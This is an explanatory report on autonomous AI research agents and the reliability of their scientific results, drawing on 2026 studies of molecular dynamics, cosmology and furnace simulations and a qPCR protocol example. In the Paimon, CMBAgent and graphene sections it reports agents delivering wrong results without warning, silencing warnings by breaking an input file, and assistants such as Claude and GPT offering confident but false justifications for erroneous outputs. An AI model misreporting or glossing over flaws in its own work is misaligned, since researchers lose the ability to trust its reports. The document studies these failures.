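# Autonomous research agents in scientific simulation, protocol design and scenario modelling, and the reliability of their results

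## What research agents do and what makes a scientific result reliable

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that carries out scientific work over many steps. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. A researcher gives the agent a scientific goal and some tools, such as a simulation program, a literature database or the controls of a laboratory robot, and the agent works towards the goal without instruction at each step. These agents now run computer simulations, write laboratory protocols, build scenario models and report what they find. Their ability to do this work does not establish that their results are reliable. The terms used to discuss reliability are older than language models and come largely from engineers who had to decide how far to trust their own simulations.

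### The agent loop

A language model alone only turns an input into an output. The software around it, known as the harness or scaffold, makes it an agent by passing its outputs to tools and returning the results to it. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats this loop as a defining part, because without one a system "answers once and stops". A harness also includes a list of available tools and a component that selects what the model sees at each step. Most add a memory, a log and safety limits. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together, as the AI developer Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

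Suppose a battery researcher wants to know how fast lithium ions move through a candidate solid electrolyte, the material between a battery's electrodes. The researcher gives the agent this goal in a written request. The agent plans to find a published description of the forces between the atoms, build a model crystal, simulate its motion and calculate a diffusion coefficient. In its first tool call, it writes an input file and starts a molecular dynamics program, which computes the force on every atom and moves them all forward by a tiny time step, millions of times. The program returns text, which might be an error message because the simulated atoms flew apart. The agent then revises the input to shorten the time step and runs the program again. Once a run finishes, the agent computes the average squared distance that the ions travelled, which for diffusion in three dimensions grows with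 time t as 6Dt. It calculates the diffusion coefficient D from the slope and writes its report.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same cycle from the software's side. The harness assembles the conversation so far, queries the model and inspects the output. If the output names a tool, the harness runs the tool and appends the result. If the accumulated text exceeds a size limit, the harness compresses it before the next round. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead of requesting another action. In a long investigation, the model may therefore write its final report partly from summaries of its earlier steps.

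The model receives every result, but nothing in the loop guarantees that the result changes what the agent does next. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues that covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. The choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in task success and the harness for 1.5%, which suggests that better harnesses alone would not fix the problem, though newer models may do better.

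### Chatbots, scripted robots and predictors

A plain chatbot can write a simulation script, but each time the user has to run it, copy any error message back and ask for a correction. Many chat products now include their own tools, so the distinction between chatbot and agent describes two ways of working more than two kinds of product.

Laboratory automation is much older than either. A liquid-handling robot can fill hundreds of wells overnight from a fixed script, whatever the last experiment showed. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes physical action from adaptation. The scripted robot acts physically, but it does not adapt if a person selects the experiments. A Bayesian optimizer is a statistical program that adapts by picking the next experiment from the results so far, but it does not act physically if a person carries out each operation.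 Combining the robot with the optimizer makes a self-driving laboratory, which needs no language model. More autonomy does not by itself make a result more reliable. Xu and colleagues note that scripted platforms can produce very rigorous evidence with little adaptive decision-making when they couple execution tightly to measurement.

AlphaFold, a specialist system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that this kind of prediction is not scientific autonomy, because people set the problem, the form of the inputs and the measure of success. An agent might use such a predictor as one of several tools, and would then have to choose which protein to submit and how to interpret the result.

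### Three tasks

The lithium calculation is a typical example of simulation. In protocol design, a biologist might ask whether a new compound slows bacterial growth, and the agent would write step-by-step instructions for the experiment: which concentrations to test, how much liquid to put in each well, how long to incubate the plate, and which wells receive no compound. The untreated wells are the experimental control. Without them, the biologist couldn't tell whether slow growth came from the compound or from a cold incubator.

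Scenario modelling estimates what would happen under a given condition. For example, a city planner might ask an agent what evening electricity demand would be in 2040 if half the city's cars ran on batteries. The agent picks or builds a model, adds assumptions about when people charge their cars and how far they drive, and calculates the demand. The result is a projection of demand under those assumptions, not a forecast that they will hold.

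The tasks differ in how soon real-world evidence can expose a mistake. A laboratory can make the electrolyte and measure it, though that may take months. The biologist can repeat the growth experiment within days. Nobody can check the planner's figure before 2040, and even then only if about half the cars are electric.

### Degrees of autonomy

The word "autonomous" covers a wide range of arrangements, and the easiest way to place a system is to ask which decisions a person has kept:

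- The question: who decides what to investigate, and what would count as an answer?
- The method: who picks the model, the experiment or the measurement?
- Approval: who must agree before a costly or irreversible step goes ahead?
- Interpretation: who decides what the results mean, and whether they are good enough to report?

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) shows how researchers can delegate part of the method and much of the interpretation to an agent while keeping control of the question and the approval. The researchers wanted to know which oxidant, and how much of it, worked best in a chemical reaction. They set the limits of the campaign, approved it and enabled it. Within those limits, the agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the instrument data, flagged samples that had failed to transfer and named the best condition. It could not access the instrument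 directly or change its own limits. A separate analysis of the same measurements reproduced the agent's ranking.

Several authors prefer a single scale. King proposes six levels. At level 0, AI performs only the calculations that someone explicitly requests. At level 3, a system runs its own cycle of experiments within a question and a set of actions that people have defined. At level 5, it identifies important problems for itself. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) uses five levels and gives more weight to who validates the work. At its level 2, systems execute research, but a human researcher must still judge the results. Xu and colleagues object to such scales. They list six decisions that a laboratory workflow may delegate, from bringing a sample to an instrument to confirming a claim, and point out that a system can automate any subset of them. Two platforms at the same level may keep very different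 records of what physically happened.

The list of decisions is more useful than the level for judging a particular result, because it shows where a person might have caught an error. King concedes much of this. His levels measure only human intervention, and he notes that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work.

### From Adam to end-to-end systems

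Researchers had automated parts of scientific reasoning by the 1960s, when the Stanford program DENDRAL began inferring molecular structures from mass spectra. The robot Adam, which King and colleagues described in papers in 2004 and 2009, also ran laboratory experiments. It represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, selected experiments to distinguish among them, carried these out with robotic equipment and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who built Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Its successor Eve, described in a 2015 paper, screened candidate drugs and relied more on efficient search than on explicit hypotheses. Neither robot used a language model, and both worked in narrow domains that their designers had prepared in advance.

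Language models reduced the preparation that research agents needed. In 2023, the chemistry agent Coscientist combined language models with web search, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform experiments, and ChemCrow gave a language model a set of specialist chemical tools. The AI Scientist followed in 2024 and went from an idea through code and analysis to a finished manuscript, entirely in software. The end-to-end systems of 2025 and 2026 moved further into the natural sciences. Google's Co-Scientist uses several agents to propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Robin, which combines literature-search and data-analysis agents, proposed a drug candidate for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, a robotic facility that outside users operate through software. Bisht and colleagues observe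 that in the examples they examined, including the eye-disease candidate, people still specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

### Verification and validation

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) distinguishes verification from validation, terms often used interchangeably in everyday speech. Verification determines how accurately a program solves a mathematical model's equations, while validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Roache (1998) repeats a shorter version, in which verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations".

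Verification and validation apply to laboratory procedures as well as equations. Verifying a procedure means checking that the robot dispensed the specified volumes in the specified order, while validating it means checking that the experiment could answer the question.

A prediction of how long a ball takes to fall can pass the first check and fail the second. The National Research Council uses the example of predicting a bowling ball's fall time from 100 metres when the only available tower is 60 metres high. The simplest model includes gravity but not air drag, and gives a fall time of t = √(2h/g), where h is the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the ball takes 4.5 seconds to fall. Anyone can verify this answer by solving the equation by hand. It is also close to the true time for a bowling ball, since adding the standard formula for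 air drag changes it to about 4.6 seconds, a difference no larger than the typical timing error in the example.

For a basketball, the program solves the same equation and again gets 4.5 seconds. But a basketball is light for its size, and with air drag it takes about 6.1 seconds to fall. The program made no arithmetical mistake, but its equation leaves out drag, so checking the arithmetic further or using a finer numerical method would not reveal the problem.

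Fitting the model to data can hide the error at first. Someone who estimates g from basketball drops of 10 to 50 metres gets a value near 7.7 instead of 9.81, because weaker gravity partly mimics air drag. The fitted curve then matches the measured times fairly well. The Council's remedy is a validation experiment, a 60-metre drop not used in the fitting. The fitted equation predicts 3.9 seconds, but the ball takes about 4.2, a gap that a stopwatch accurate to a tenth of a second can detect. Even if the model passes this test for a bowling ball, some doubt remains about its prediction for 100 metres, since nobody has observed a fall from that height. The Council says the right degree of confidence in that prediction is hard to quantify formally.

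Validation therefore always applies to a particular use and range of conditions. It also requires measurement, and Bisht and colleagues regard slow, incomplete physical checks as the bottleneck to discovery in the natural sciences.

### Reproducibility

The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. The basketball calculation is reproducible, because anyone who runs the code will get 4.5 seconds, but that answer is wrong.

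Research agents complicate the idea of reproducibility because both the agent and the code it wrote can be rerun. Rerunning the code tests reproducibility in the Academies' sense. Rerunning the agent from the original request may produce different code and a different answer, because a language model's output varies between runs. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. One good result is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will do on the next request.

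### Silent failure

A silent failure is a wrong result that arrives without a crash, warning or other visible sign. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) shows how small a change can cause one in molecular dynamics. If a researcher asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second) and the agent uses 1, it has departed from the instructions, but the physics is still valid. At 10 femtoseconds the simulation crashes at once, so the error is obvious. At 3 femtoseconds it runs to the end and returns plausible numbers, but the thermodynamics is wrong, and a reader can find the error only by inspecting the script.

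Silent failures need not involve a wrong theory. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) reports a test on a circuit of two equal resistors that should halve a 5-volt supply. With one end of the lower resistor left unconnected, the circuit simulator ngspice gave 5.00 volts instead of 2.50 and raised no error. The simulator had correctly solved the circuit in its input file, which was not the circuit that anyone wanted. Unlike the basketball error, this one is a failure of verification, and a comparison of the file with the intended design would expose it. (The paper itself uses "validation" for that sort of check on the file; usage varies between fields.)

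An agent's loop is poorly suited to finding such errors. A crash returns an error message that the agent can use to revise its work, but a silent failure returns a clean log and a number, so the agent has no prompt to try again and may go straight to its report. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes an agent that simulates how the internal structure of materials evolves. One component of the agent checks whether the run executed, and a separate one addresses the question "should the result be believed?" by testing the finished output against physical laws that any correct answer must obey. Passing these tests shows only that the result broke none of the laws tested, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a measurement.

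## Simulations that finish but give wrong answers

A molecular dynamics program will run almost any combination of atoms, forces and settings that it can parse. It has no access to the researcher's request, so it cannot detect when its input describes a different experiment. An agent that turns a request into a simulation makes dozens of choices, and many of them can be wrong without stopping the run. In 2026 several groups studied how often this happens and at which steps.

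### From a request to a diffusion coefficient

One of the most thorough tests used Paimon, a system that researchers at Seoul National University present in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*. One agent in Paimon plans the calculation and passes each part to an agent that operates a single software package. The researchers asked Paimon to run a "quick" simulation of a lithium salt in an organic solvent at room temperature and calculate the diffusion coefficient of the lithium ions. They also gave it a written guide to the procedure, based mainly on a published study of the same liquids.

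The calculation starts with a force field (also called an interatomic potential), which is the formula or trained neural network the program uses to compute the force on each atom. The Paimon request specified one, but often the agent has to choose. *ChatAtom* (Mohanty, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up candidates in a registry instead of relying on the language model's memory. The agent in *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) can select a potential itself. Its developers checked its calculations for aluminium against a conventional software toolkit, but they used a specified potential, so the comparison tests the agent's procedure more than its choice of potential. A bad choice is hard to notice because a force field developed for one material will often return forces for another without an error message.

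Next the agent builds the liquid. It has to convert a concentration into whole numbers of molecules, keep the total between 950 and 1,150 atoms, and pack the molecules into a box without overlaps. If it miscounts, the simulation still runs normally but models the wrong solution.

The agent then writes an input script for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program. One of ChatAtom's rules sets the order of three commands, and a script that breaks it fails at startup, so the mistake is easy to notice. Another rule requires the agent to give the atoms starting velocities that match the requested temperature. A script that breaks this rule may still run, but it starts from a state that does not fit the conditions it is supposed to simulate.

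Before measuring anything, Paimon lets the liquid settle. To save time, it gives every hydrogen atom the mass of tritium, which is about three times as heavy. Heavier atoms vibrate more slowly, so the program can take steps of 2 femtoseconds instead of 1. In classical mechanics, the masses do not affect how the atoms arrange themselves at equilibrium, so the substitution is harmless at this stage. It would change how fast the atoms move, so the agent must restore the real mass before it measures diffusion.

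The volume of the box fluctuates while the liquid settles. The agent averages the density over the last 0.2 nanoseconds, picks the moment when the density was closest to that average, and starts the main run from there at fixed volume. In some tests the analysis agent misread the LAMMPS log file and picked the wrong moment without detecting the error. A main run started from that moment could still finish normally, but at the wrong density.

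Finally, the agent fits a straight line to the ions' average squared displacement and gets the diffusion coefficient from its slope. Under the guide, the agent must extend the run by a nanosecond if the fit has an R² below 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit. A unit conversion error at this step can make the coefficient wrong even when the simulation is correct.

An agent can also cause a silent failure while fixing a visible problem. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) describe a case from their simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. A language model rewrote an input file to get rid of some warnings, and in doing so removed the event that drove the solver. The program exited without simulating any time steps. The researchers now use fixed code instead of the model to build as much of the input as possible.

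### Benign, loud and silent errors

Paimon's developers classify errors by their effect on the delivered result. A benign error departs from the instructions but leaves the physics sound. A loud error crashes the run or gives an obviously impossible value, as when an agent sets the temperature to 3,000 kelvin instead of 300. A silent error lets the run finish and return a plausible number that doesn't mean what it should. They describe these categories as regions on a continuous scale, since the same mistake can move from one to another as it grows.

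They first tested the agent that writes LAMMPS scripts on three tasks, collecting 100 scripts for most combinations of task and configuration. A language model marked each script against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Human experts examined 50 of the scripts without seeing the criteria, and their verdicts matched the model's on all 50. Every script in the test had valid syntax because the agent could check for syntax errors before submitting.

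Many of the scripts were still wrong. When the agent could consult only the LAMMPS documentation, 1% of its scripts for measuring lithium displacement passed. The task required it to remove any drift of the whole liquid, but in every failed script it used an option that subtracts the average motion of the selected atoms, in this case the lithium ions. This removed part of the movement it was supposed to measure. The pass rate rose to 66% when a second language model marked the relevant passages in the documentation.

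Pass rates improved similarly on the other two tasks. For thermal conductivity, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72% with the marked-up documentation, and to 95% when other language models also reviewed each script. The most common fault in that task was a missing command option. On the hardest task, simulating copper atoms landing on a tantalum nitride surface, none of the scripts passed at first, 34% passed with both aids, and 64% passed when GPT-5.4 replaced the smaller models. The experts examined five of the GPT-5.4 scripts and found two loud errors and no silent ones. This is encouraging, but five scripts are far too few to show that a better model makes silent errors rare.

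A full simulation in the lithium workflow takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor, so to test the whole workflow, the developers gave the agents precomputed results whenever they passed a stage. This allowed 300 runs of each configuration. The basic system reached a correct diffusion coefficient in 29.7% of its runs. The figure rose to 74.7% when the developers added data files that state their own conventions, reviews by other models, and records of earlier successful runs. Letting the models reason for longer raised it to 90.0%, though in only 100 runs.

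Errors compound over a workflow like this one, because the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage. With five stages, a 95% success rate at each gives 77% overall (0.95⁵). A system that is reliable on short calculations may therefore not be reliable on long ones, even if the individual steps are no harder.

Some wrong results were also close enough to the correct value that a researcher who knew roughly what to expect would have had little reason to question them. Before the developers added the reviewing models, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last stage failed it while reporting a diffusion coefficient within a factor of two of the correct value. Adding the reviewing models reduced this to 7.5%.

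The developers then ran the workflow 30 times with real simulations, ten for each of three solvents. 22 runs had no errors, 4 had benign errors, 4 had silent errors and none had loud errors. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the silent error rate is wide, from about 5% to 30%. A single GPT-5 agent with the same guide and tools did worse, with 17 acceptable runs, 1 loud error and 12 silent errors. A researcher who discarded the one obviously bad result would still have had 12 wrong results among the remaining 29. The developers caution that they did not tune the single agent, so the comparison does not show that several agents are generally better than one.

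Some of the variation between Paimon's runs came from how the planning agent handled a borderline fit. In seven runs, the first straight-line fit fell slightly short of the required 0.97. The agent extended the simulation in three of them, as the guide instructs. In another three it reported the unfinished value with a warning, which the developers counted as benign, and in one it reported the value without a warning, which they counted as silent. The agent had cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation, so the wording may have encouraged it to stop early. The developers also cite an earlier comparison in which groups of human researchers solving the same simulation problem disagreed by more than statistical uncertainty could explain. They expect clearer instructions to reduce the variation that comes from the agent.

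### Why a time step can be too long without crashing

The time step is the simplest example of a setting that can make results wrong without causing an error. A single vibrating chemical bond shows why a step of 3 femtoseconds can corrupt the results while a step of 10 femtoseconds crashes the run.

The carbon-hydrogen bond is a good choice, since all three of Paimon's solvents contain it. It vibrates once every 11.1 femtoseconds, a frequency that chemists write as about 3,000 cm⁻¹. If the bond is modelled as a mass m on a spring, with displacement q, momentum p and angular frequency ω, its energy is p²/2m + mω²q²/2.

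Velocity Verlet, a standard method for moving atoms forward in time, advances this system by a time step Δt in three moves. It updates the momentum over half a step, the position over a full step, and the momentum over another half step:

- p½ = p − ½Δt·mω²q
- q′ = q + Δt·p½/m
- p′ = p½ − ½Δt·mω²q′

Now write a for ωΔt/2 and combine the three lines:

- q′ = (1 − 2a²)q + (Δt/m)p
- p′ = (1 − 2a²)p − mω²Δt(1 − a²)q

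These equations look simpler if the momentum is rescaled to P = p/[mω√(1 − a²)]. Each time step then rotates the point (q, P) about the origin by an angle θ, where sin(θ/2) = a. A rotation leaves q² + P² unchanged. Multiplying that sum by mω²/2 gives the quantity that the method conserves:

p²/[2m(1 − a²)] + mω²q²/2

Oberhofer, Dellago and Boresch give the same expression in *Single molecule pulling with large time steps*, and *Non-unique Hamiltonians for Discrete Symplectic Dynamics* (2024) gives an equivalent one in different units. The expression resembles the true energy, except that the momentum term is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − a²). *Uncertainty Quantification for Molecular Dynamics* (2018) explains that the computed points lie exactly on the path of a different oscillator from the one in the input file, with a mass and frequency that depend on the time step.

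The rotation exists only if a is less than 1, which requires a time step below 2/ω, or about 3.5 femtoseconds for this bond. Above that limit, the amplitude of the motion grows without bound. At 10 femtoseconds, each step multiplies it by about 30, so the run fails almost immediately.

Second, the simulated vibration is too fast. The point turns through θ in each time step, so the simulated frequency is θ/Δt, and its ratio to the true frequency is arcsin(a)/a. With a time step of 3 femtoseconds, a is 0.848 and the frequency is 19% too high.

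Third, the bond stretches too far. The two terms in the conserved quantity have equal averages over a vibration. If the simulation holds the momenta at the right temperature T, the average of p² is mkT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The position variance, the average of q², is then kT/[mω²(1 − a²)]. The correct value is kT/(mω²), so the variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − a²), or about 3.5 with a time step of 3 femtoseconds.

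| Time step (femtoseconds) | Error in frequency | Position variance relative to the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% too high | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.4% too high | 1.09 |
| 2 | 6.3% too high | 1.47 |
| 3 | 19% too high | 3.55 |
| 4 | unstable | unstable |

The reported temperature does not reveal the problem, because molecular dynamics programs compute it from the atoms' momenta. It reads 300 kelvin while the bond stretches as it would at nearly 1,070 kelvin. Other methods of controlling temperature produce errors in different quantities. With the algorithm in *A simple and effective Verlet-type algorithm for simulating Langevin dynamics* (2012), the positions have the right spread, but the variance of the velocities is too small by a factor of 1 − a².

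Checking the total energy can help if the researcher looks at more than drift. *Path Integral Methods in Atomistic Modelling* (2026) compares simulations of liquid water at three time steps and shows that for small steps the energy fluctuates around a constant value, with smaller fluctuations at shorter steps. The spring behaves similarly at any stable step because the method conserves a quantity close to the total energy. A test that only checks for drift could therefore pass at 3 femtoseconds. Repeating the run with a shorter step and comparing the results would be more informative.

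This illustration does not estimate the error in a real diffusion coefficient, because real bonds are not perfect springs, they exchange energy with their surroundings, and many simulations hold bonds to hydrogen rigid, which removes this vibration. But a related effect does appear in simulations of real molecules. Oberhofer and colleagues simulated a peptide of 109 atoms with time steps of up to 3.2 femtoseconds, close to the stability limit. The temperature dropped by up to 5% in the first few steps, an amount consistent with one vibration near 3,000 cm⁻¹ for each hydrogen. In separate equilibrium runs with steps above 2 femtoseconds, the hydrogen atoms had up to about 10% less kinetic energy than heavier atoms.

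They had chosen the long steps deliberately. Their method for calculating free energy corrects for the approximate motion, and the results agreed with those from a step of 0.5 femtoseconds. Whether a time step is acceptable depends on the quantity the researcher wants, so an agent cannot decide this by checking that the run is stable.

### CMBAgent with and without documentation

Paimon's agents had an expert guide to their task. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) studied what happens when an agent lacks that kind of help. They tested CMBAgent, an open-source research agent for cosmology, on 18 astrophysical tasks.

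Fourteen tasks were short calculations with CAMB, a program that predicts the properties of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Each system attempted each task ten times. Each attempt's score was the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for using the right physical parameters and one for producing a curve close to the reference. An attempt scored zero if it did not produce a file of the right shape.

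| System | Attempts with a valid output file | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | about 0 |
| CMBAgent without CAMB documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with CAMB documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

The middle row, for the agent without documentation, is the worrying one. This agent usually produced a file, but in about 47% of all its attempts the parameters were acceptable and the curve was wrong. The bare model mostly failed visibly, because its code did not work. Giving a weak model a loop in which to fix its crashes had turned many of these obvious failures into wrong results that are harder to notice.

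Documentation solved most of this, but two tasks still scored below 0.1. In one, most attempts left out a setting that controls how CAMB scales its output, making the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000. In the other, the agent correctly calculated a quantity that varies with angular scale but then replaced the whole curve with its average. The documentation covered neither point.

The remaining four tasks were small research problems, with five attempts at each. In one, the agent had to infer the mass and concentration of the dark matter halo around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the speed at which the galaxy rotates. These data do not separate the two quantities well, because a heavy, diffuse halo can produce much the same rotation as a lighter, denser one. The largest of the five mass estimates was nearly 1,000 times the smallest. Three attempts gave concentrations that Rawat and Flek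 consider unphysical: two were too low, and one was at the upper limit of the range the agent had allowed. The agent mentioned elongated uncertainty contours in one attempt, but it did not warn in any of them that its estimates were physically unreasonable.

The agent's results on exoplanets also varied between attempts. It had to find the mass at which the relation between a planet's mass and its radius changes. Two attempts came close to the published value of 127 Earth masses, one gave 203, and another used an inconsistent scale, so its result could not be compared directly. In the fourth problem, on gravitational lensing, only one attempt finished. Its estimate was biased by about 5%, roughly four times the published uncertainty, and the agent did not point this out.

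The first research problem used supernovae to estimate the density of dark energy, which the agent did well. The prompt in Rawat and Flek's appendix also explicitly asks for the universe's expansion rate, so they are wrong to criticise the agent for estimating it without authorisation. It is still fair to fault the agent for not warning that supernova data alone cannot determine the expansion rate, since the test was meant to check for that warning.

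The main limitation is that the evaluation used GPT-4o-mini, which was a small, cheap model well before 2026, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. With five attempts per problem, the research tasks are better read as case studies, and Rawat and Flek describe that part of the evaluation as qualitative.

### Wrong equations that look right

An agent may also solve the wrong equation correctly. In *From Data to Theory*, Alfred and Sundararaghavan (2026) had agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 fit known laws of materials science to published data. Both models correctly recalled two textbook laws, but neither fully recalled Kuhn's equation, which relates the electronic energy gap of certain chain-like molecules to their length. When the agents had to extract the equation from a paper, GPT-5 got all of it and GPT-4 left out a term.

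The incomplete equation fitted almost as well as the full one, with an R² of 0.9764 against 0.9770. The missing term was small over the range of the data, and a slight change in the fitted constant made up for most of it. In the basketball problem, a weaker gravity mimicked the effect of air drag in the same way. Fit alone would give a researcher no good reason to prefer the correct equation.

Wrong equations are harder to spot in a simulation that combines several kinds of physics. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows a researcher with no background in fluid mechanics who used AI coding assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, from methane gas on copper foil. The assistants, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (later replaced by GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the input files, and the researcher ran them and checked the results.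 Asking for the complete simulation in a single request never produced one that converged. Building it in six stages worked, after 71 documented prompts across two assistants and two sets of instructions.

Both assistants made the same mistake about how methane moves through the furnace. Let Y be the methane's share of the gas by mass, ρ the gas density and u the velocity. The correct equation represents the flow of methane mass with the term ∇·(ρuY), where ∇· measures the net outflow from a point. If Y is the same everywhere and nothing reacts, this term equals Y∇·(ρu), which is zero in steady flow because mass is conserved. The methane share therefore correctly stays uniform.

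The assistants used ∇·(uY) instead. This works for a fluid of constant density, but the gas in the furnace warms from 300 to 1,273 kelvin and expands about fourfold. When Y is uniform, the wrong term equals Y∇·u, and ∇·u was about 100 per second in the hot zone. The equation therefore removed methane that no reaction had consumed, around the hot copper where a real reaction would remove it. In one version, the methane share fell to about 27% of its value at the inlet.

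The picture looked as though it showed chemical reactions. To test this, Chiang and He recommend switching off all the reactions and comparing the methane share at the inlet and outlet. If the two differ by more than 0.01%, the error is in the transport equation. This check requires some understanding of what the simulation should do, but not an expert's ability to judge whether a result looks right.

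The second problem appeared after the transport equation was correct. Carbon should settle more slowly as the copper fills up, because less bare surface remains. Claude's first version of the surface model left out the factor that represents this. A later version included it but inverted the gas density formula, and the copper was 98.5% covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast. The simulation still converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 100%, and the mass balance was accurate almost to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

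When the researcher questioned the speed, Claude explained it with the Damköhler number, the ratio of the reaction rate to the rate at which gas flow or diffusion supplies the reactants. The researcher asked twice more and got a longer version of the argument, then the same conclusion framed differently. A low Damköhler number can explain why the reaction barely changes the amount of methane in the gas, but not why the surface should fill in half a second. Dividing the number of available surface sites by the deposition rate gives an independent estimate on the order of 100 seconds. Claude had offered similar explanations for two earlier versions of the model, which contained different mistakes. Only a manual audit of the equations and code found all the mistakes.

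In two cases, GPT's simulation showed almost no reaction because of errors in the density formula and, in one case, a wrong unit for carbon's molar mass. GPT similarly interpreted the absence of a reaction as a physical result. Chiang and He found this kind of confident justification in three of their four combinations of assistant and instructions. When asked to check its own equations, Claude produced, in their words, "more sophisticated wrong arguments, not corrections".

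An error in a single number lasted even longer. GPT set the gas velocity at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second, and the mistake remained for 13 more prompts because the first check had covered the shape of the flow, which was fine, but not its speed. A hand calculation would have caught it. The furnace receives 100.5 cubic centimetres of gas per minute, measured at standard conditions. At the furnace's low pressure and an inlet temperature of 300 kelvin, the gas occupies about 1,040 times that volume. Dividing that flow by the area of the one-inch tube gives a velocity of 3.45 metres per second.

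Better instructions helped with some of these problems. In a second set of trials, the assistants received explicit rules from the literature, including the correct form of the transport equation, and the number of prompts in the final stage fell from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. But Claude's 200-fold error occurred in these trials. The study cannot show how common such errors are, because it involved one beginner working on one problem, and the operator classified the failures without an independent reviewer. It does show that an assistant's explanation of a surprising result can be fluent and relevant without being evidence that the result is correct.

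### Tests on newer models

These studies span several generations of models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones have since appeared. None of the later work described here reruns the CMBAgent or graphene tests on those newer models. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (Xu and Borrett, 2026) comes closest for cosmology. It introduces a newer system, from a team that includes one of CMBAgent's developers, Xu, that explores data without a fixed question. Given maps from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope, the system produced a report whose title offered "scale-cut recommendations", meaning advice on which angular scales to use. Xu and Borrett state in their own paper that the results are not recommendations and "should be treated with much caution". The telescope team's official analysis, with far more extensive tests, supports using much finer scales than the agent's reference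 limits. Xu and Borrett also thank members of that team for pointing out a problem with how the first version of their paper framed the results.

In November 2026, Mohanty and colleagues tested ChatAtom with six frontier models on eight molecular dynamics simulation requests. ChatAtom uses one agent to write the script and another to review it against a set of rules. When the models wrote scripts without ChatAtom, 92 of 144 ran. With ChatAtom, 132 ran. Three of the requests had published reference values, so the team could also check the answers. The number of correct results rose from 25 to 50 out of 54 with ChatAtom.

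This large improvement suggests that even frontier models benefit from a good harness on this kind of work. The silent error rate remains uncertain, however, because the headline figure measures only whether the script ran for the other five requests. The three requests with reference values are also likely to be easier than most research problems, since someone had already published the answer.

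ChatAtom can also run a series of simulations unattended. The user approves one script as a template, and the agent then changes only the parameters under study, such as temperature or crack length. Keeping everything else fixed makes the runs comparable, but every run will also share any silent error in the template, and comparing the runs may not reveal it.

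## Laboratory protocols that can run and protocols that answer the question

Like a simulation program, a laboratory robot carries out almost any instructions it can parse, whether or not they amount to a sensible experiment. The robot's mistakes are harder to undo, because, as *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can reverse a contaminated well or recover a used reagent.

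### Four properties of a protocol

Suppose a food laboratory wants to know whether a burger sold as beef contains horse meat. It could use quantitative PCR (qPCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA and measures the copies with a fluorescent dye. A robot fills the wells of a plastic plate with DNA from the burger (the template) and a mixture of enzyme, dye and primers. Primers are short pieces of DNA that determine which stretch gets copied. A machine called a thermocycler then heats and cools the plate about 40 times, and each cycle roughly doubles the number of copies.

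At least one well, the no-template control, gets everything except the burger's DNA, so it should stay dark. If it lights up, horse DNA has come from somewhere other than the burger, and the glow in the burger's wells may have come from there too.

A protocol for this plate needs four properties, and it can have each one without the next:

- **Well-formed code:** the robot's software accepts every command. The commands may still tell the robot arm to push the plate into a thermocycler with its lid closed.
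- **Physical executability:** the robots can carry out every movement. They may still use one pipette tip for the template and then for the control.
- **Validity for the assay:** the steps follow the rules that make this kind of measurement (the assay) meaningful, such as a fresh tip for the control. The plate may still have too few wells to settle the question.
- **Power to answer the question:** the measurement, properly done, can tell the possible answers apart.

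The shared tip does so much damage because PCR amplifies any DNA the tip carries over. If a well starts with N₀ molecules, it holds about N₀ × 2ⁿ after n cycles. A control well that receives a thousandth of the template therefore reaches the same brightness only about ten cycles later, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the burger's wells light up at cycle 22, the control lights up at about cycle 32, well before the run ends. The researcher can see that the control is contaminated but can't tell whether the DNA came from the tip or the reagents.

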